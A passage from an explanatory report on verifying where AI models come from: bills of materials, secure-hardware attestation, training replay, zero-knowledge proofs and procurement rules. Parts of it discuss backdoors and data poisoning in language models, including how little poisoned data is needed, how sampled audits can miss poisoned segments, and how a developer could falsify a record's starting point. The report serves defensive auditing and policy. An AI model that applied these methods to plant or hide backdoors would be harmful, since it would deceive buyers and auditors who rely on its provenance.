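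The problem is mostly poor record-keeping. Four collections disclosed all their inputs except a setting for decimal arithmetic and the exact recipe for each part of the model. When Liu and Tsai supplied those two details, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor. Without the details, they had reproduced none of the files in the most popular 4-bit format.

A proposal by Sharif to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, would cover signatures for both full-precision and quantized weights. Liu and Tsai point out that the proposal records a hash of the quantization tool. The hash identifies the tool, but someone with a different computer couldn't use it to work out how to build an equivalent one.

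### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials describes what the signed files are and what went into them. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as ways to list the components of ordinary software. SPDX 3.0 added descriptions of models and datasets, and can record which dataset a developer used to train a model. CycloneDX can include a model's documentation and record the models it was derived from. Cosign, a signing tool from Sigstore, works with both formats.

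In either format, the Texas company could name its model, give the model's hash, and list the exact Qwen release as its ancestor. But the company fills in these entries itself, and a valid signature on a false entry only shows who made the false claim. Fingerprints can help check these entries.

Cisco proposes that a model's bill of materials should record:

- the base models and how the developer changed them
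- the major datasets, and any models that generated synthetic data
- any teacher models, and the reward models that scored attempts during reinforcement learning
- the licenses
- everyone who still has access after deployment

These fields would help an agency whichever view of origin it took. Inkling's record would list Kimi K2.5 as a source of training data but not as a base model. An agency that cared only about inherited weights could accept Inkling, while one that excluded anything a Chinese model had helped to make would know to ask for more details. The last field would help an agency that cared mainly about control.

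The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track. One group of recommendations in their November 2026 report is titled "Know What Is Running". According to Smalley, the committees want a standard for where models come from and an AI bill of materials.

A more detailed proposal was already before Congress. In June, Representative Janelle Bynum's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed that the Defense Department buy goods or services that use AI only from contractors that supply a bill of materials. Contractors would have to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request. The bill of materials would list each model's name, version, supplier, origin, lineage, license and "integrity reference", which is presumably a hash. For each dataset, it would also give the country of origin.

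The amendment doesn't define a model's origin, so a contractor with a retrained Qwen model might reasonably write "United States" if it believed the training was a substantial transformation. Lineage is a separate entry, so the contractor would still have to disclose Qwen. This design is sensible because the department could learn what it needs for a security review without first settling the legal question of origin.

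Another bill, the READ AI Models Act, takes a voluntary approach. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, run a pilot program to develop templates for documenting models. The House Science Committee approved the bill 35–0.

### Training inside secure hardware

Some processors have a secure mode that isolates a program and its memory from whoever operates the machine. The chip hashes the software as it starts and signs a report with a secret key. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that on current systems, an outsider checks separate reports from the main processor and the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after both checks succeed.

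The Texas company could run its fine-tuning job in this mode and have the job add the hashes of the base model, the data and the result to the report. The agency would then know which program had turned which inputs into the finished model, even if it didn't trust the company's staff. It would still have to trust the chip makers, and somebody would have to read the program, because the hardware would also attest a program that mixed in poisoned examples.

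*EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that covers training and fine-tuning as well as running a model. When only the main processor has a secure mode, doing all the training inside it is often impractical. For that case, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) keeps a small trusted program on the main processor and sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary GPU. The trusted program then repeats a random sample of the calculations to catch false results from the GPU.

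### Re-running the training

An auditor can also repeat part of a training run and compare the weights. This is difficult because computers round after almost every calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 rounds to 100 at each step, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) rounds to 101. Different GPUs add numbers in different orders, so an honest auditor can get slightly different weights.

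*SciCheck* (2026) allows for small differences. The developer divides the run into segments and commits to the weights at the start and end of each by publishing hashes. Only then does a random draw choose which segments the auditor will re-run, so the developer can't prepare just those. If the auditor checks k of N segments and the developer cheated in m of them, the chance of catching at least one is roughly

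1 − (1 − k/N)^m

Suppose a developer secretly used poisoned data in 10 of 10,000 segments. An auditor who checked 100 segments would have about a 10% chance of finding one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to check about 2,600, or a quarter of the run. This is a serious weakness against backdoors, which may need very little poisoned data. Sharif cites research in which about 250 documents were enough, whatever the size of the model. A small enough change could also fall within the difference the auditor allows for rounding.

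When two companies have trained the same model and disagree about the result, *Verde* (2025) has a referee compare their hashes to find the first step at which the two runs differ. Only that step is in dispute, so the whole run doesn't have to be repeated. But someone has to pay for a second run in the first place, and at least one of the two companies has to be honest.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) instead removed the rounding differences in *OPEN-1B*. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every supported machine, from laptops to data-center GPUs, but runs more slowly as a result. They trained a model from scratch this way and released its pre-training data, its code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can re-run a step and check whether the result matches bit for bit. Many volunteers could together check the whole run, though an undisclosed change could go undetected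 in any part that nobody re-ran.

### Cryptographic proofs

A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show an auditor that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing its data or weights. It first commits to the data or weights with something like a hash, then produces a proof that anyone can check quickly.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this to LoRA fine-tuning. Its proof covers each training step's predictions, the calculation of the adjustments and the resulting update to the adapter. LoRA suits such proofs because the base weights stay fixed, so the company can commit to them once. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fails if the company swaps in an example not on its approved list, changes the settings or skips a step.

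*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets a developer prove something easier, a finished model's score on a test. The developer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the questions, so the developer can't switch to a better model for the test or adjust the model to fit the questions. The proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model. It also uses a rounded copy of the weights, so a buyer would also want evidence that the copy behaves like the product.

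The costs differ greatly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives the figures for secure hardware, which are for running a model rather than training one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the LoRA costs.

| Method | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware, running a model | 70 billion weights | Near zero, but up to 7% for a model with 8 billion weights |
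| Exact replay of pre-training | 1.61 billion weights | Slower training, plus re-running every step that an auditor checks |
| Proof of LoRA training | 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights |
| Proof of a test score | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the main calculations on 512 tokens |

A LoRA proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step it covers. At 249 seconds per step, proving 3,000 steps would take nearly nine days on one GPU, which a careful buyer might accept for a small adapter. But if the ratio held for larger jobs, proving a month of training would take about 80 years on the same hardware. Composer 2's training would be even harder to prove, because Cursor updated all of the model's roughly one trillion weights. Memory is another obstacle. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step for a 7-billion-weight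 model used 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fit on one GPU only because the software handled one layer at a time.

Secure hardware is the most plausible option for a company like Anysphere. But even if it adds little overhead when running a model, it may add more during training. Large training jobs are spread across many GPUs that constantly exchange data, and encrypting those exchanges could slow training considerably.

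### The imported base model

The Texas company can use any of these methods for its own training, but for Qwen it can record only the hash of the files it downloaded. If Alibaba had signed the files, the company could also show that they came from Alibaba. Neither the hash nor the signature would show what data Alibaba used or whether anyone had edited the weights.

The company can't fill this gap afterward. Secure hardware can attest to a training job only while it is running, and an auditor can't repeat a run without the data and intermediate checkpoints. Alibaba would have had to keep the records during training and then share them or prove claims about them. Most American open-weight models have the same gap. Donaghy and colleagues show that a developer can close it, but Kimi K2.5 has about 650 times as many weights as their model.

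A dishonest company could also start its record late. It might fine-tune Qwen on an unrecorded machine, call the result its own base model, and attest only what it did afterward. An agency should be suspicious if the first hash in a record doesn't match any published model. The company would need to explain where the hashed weights came from, ideally with a record that goes back to the random weights at the start of pre-training.

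Such a record could settle whether a developer trained a model from scratch, as Thinking Machines says it did with Inkling. An auditor could generate the random starting weights from the recorded settings, then replay the first training steps. If the developer had secretly started from a Chinese model, the recorded checkpoints wouldn't match the replayed ones.

### Support for a customs or procurement claim

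Customs and Border Protection already considers companies' own accounts of how they made a product, such as AvePoint's breakdown of programming hours. A signed record made during training would be better evidence than figures a company compiled for its application. For Composer 2, such a record could show which Kimi files Cursor started with, what kinds of training followed and how long each took.

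Location would be harder to prove. A secure chip's report identifies the chip and its software, but usually not the country the chip is in. Bynum's amendment would have contractors list the cloud regions where their AI runs, and a company could keep a similar list for training. An official would still need the cloud provider to confirm that list.

The proof of a test score could also help with the question of use. Liang and colleagues' method can show that a committed model did better than an earlier version on questions the auditor chose. An official could give Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 the same programming tasks and learn how much Cursor's training had added, without Cursor handing over its weights. That would make the facts more reliable but wouldn't settle the legal question.

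A contractor could use the record to answer an agency's questions about banned components. Under the DeepSeek order, the contractor could lose the sale if the record truthfully showed that its model was a retrained DeepSeek model.

### A true history of a harmful model

None of these records shows that a model is safe. If Alibaba had planted a backdoor in Qwen, the Texas company could hash the model correctly, fine-tune it in secure hardware and deliver it with valid signatures, and the backdoor might still work. Kliukovkin writes that a signature verifies "provenance, not intent". Liu and Tsai likewise note that when someone honestly quantizes backdoored weights, an exact replay reproduces the backdoored copy.

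This is a good reason not to treat an attestation as a safety certificate, but attestation makes some attacks harder. If a developer has published its data and auditors have replayed every training step, the developer can't have trained on secret examples or edited the weights by hand afterward. A backdoor would have to come from something in the published record, where others could look for it.

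Exact replay also makes it harder to hide a backdoor by choosing a model's supposedly random numbers, as the dishonest trainer does in Goldwasser and colleagues' example. Donaghy and colleagues' software calculates each random number from a single published seed and the number's position in the sequence. A developer therefore couldn't pick the numbers one by one, though it could still try many seeds and keep the one it liked best. A buyer could prevent that by choosing the seed.

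This protection doesn't cover the part of the Texas company's model that Alibaba trained, so the agency would still need to test the model and limit the damage a backdoor could do.
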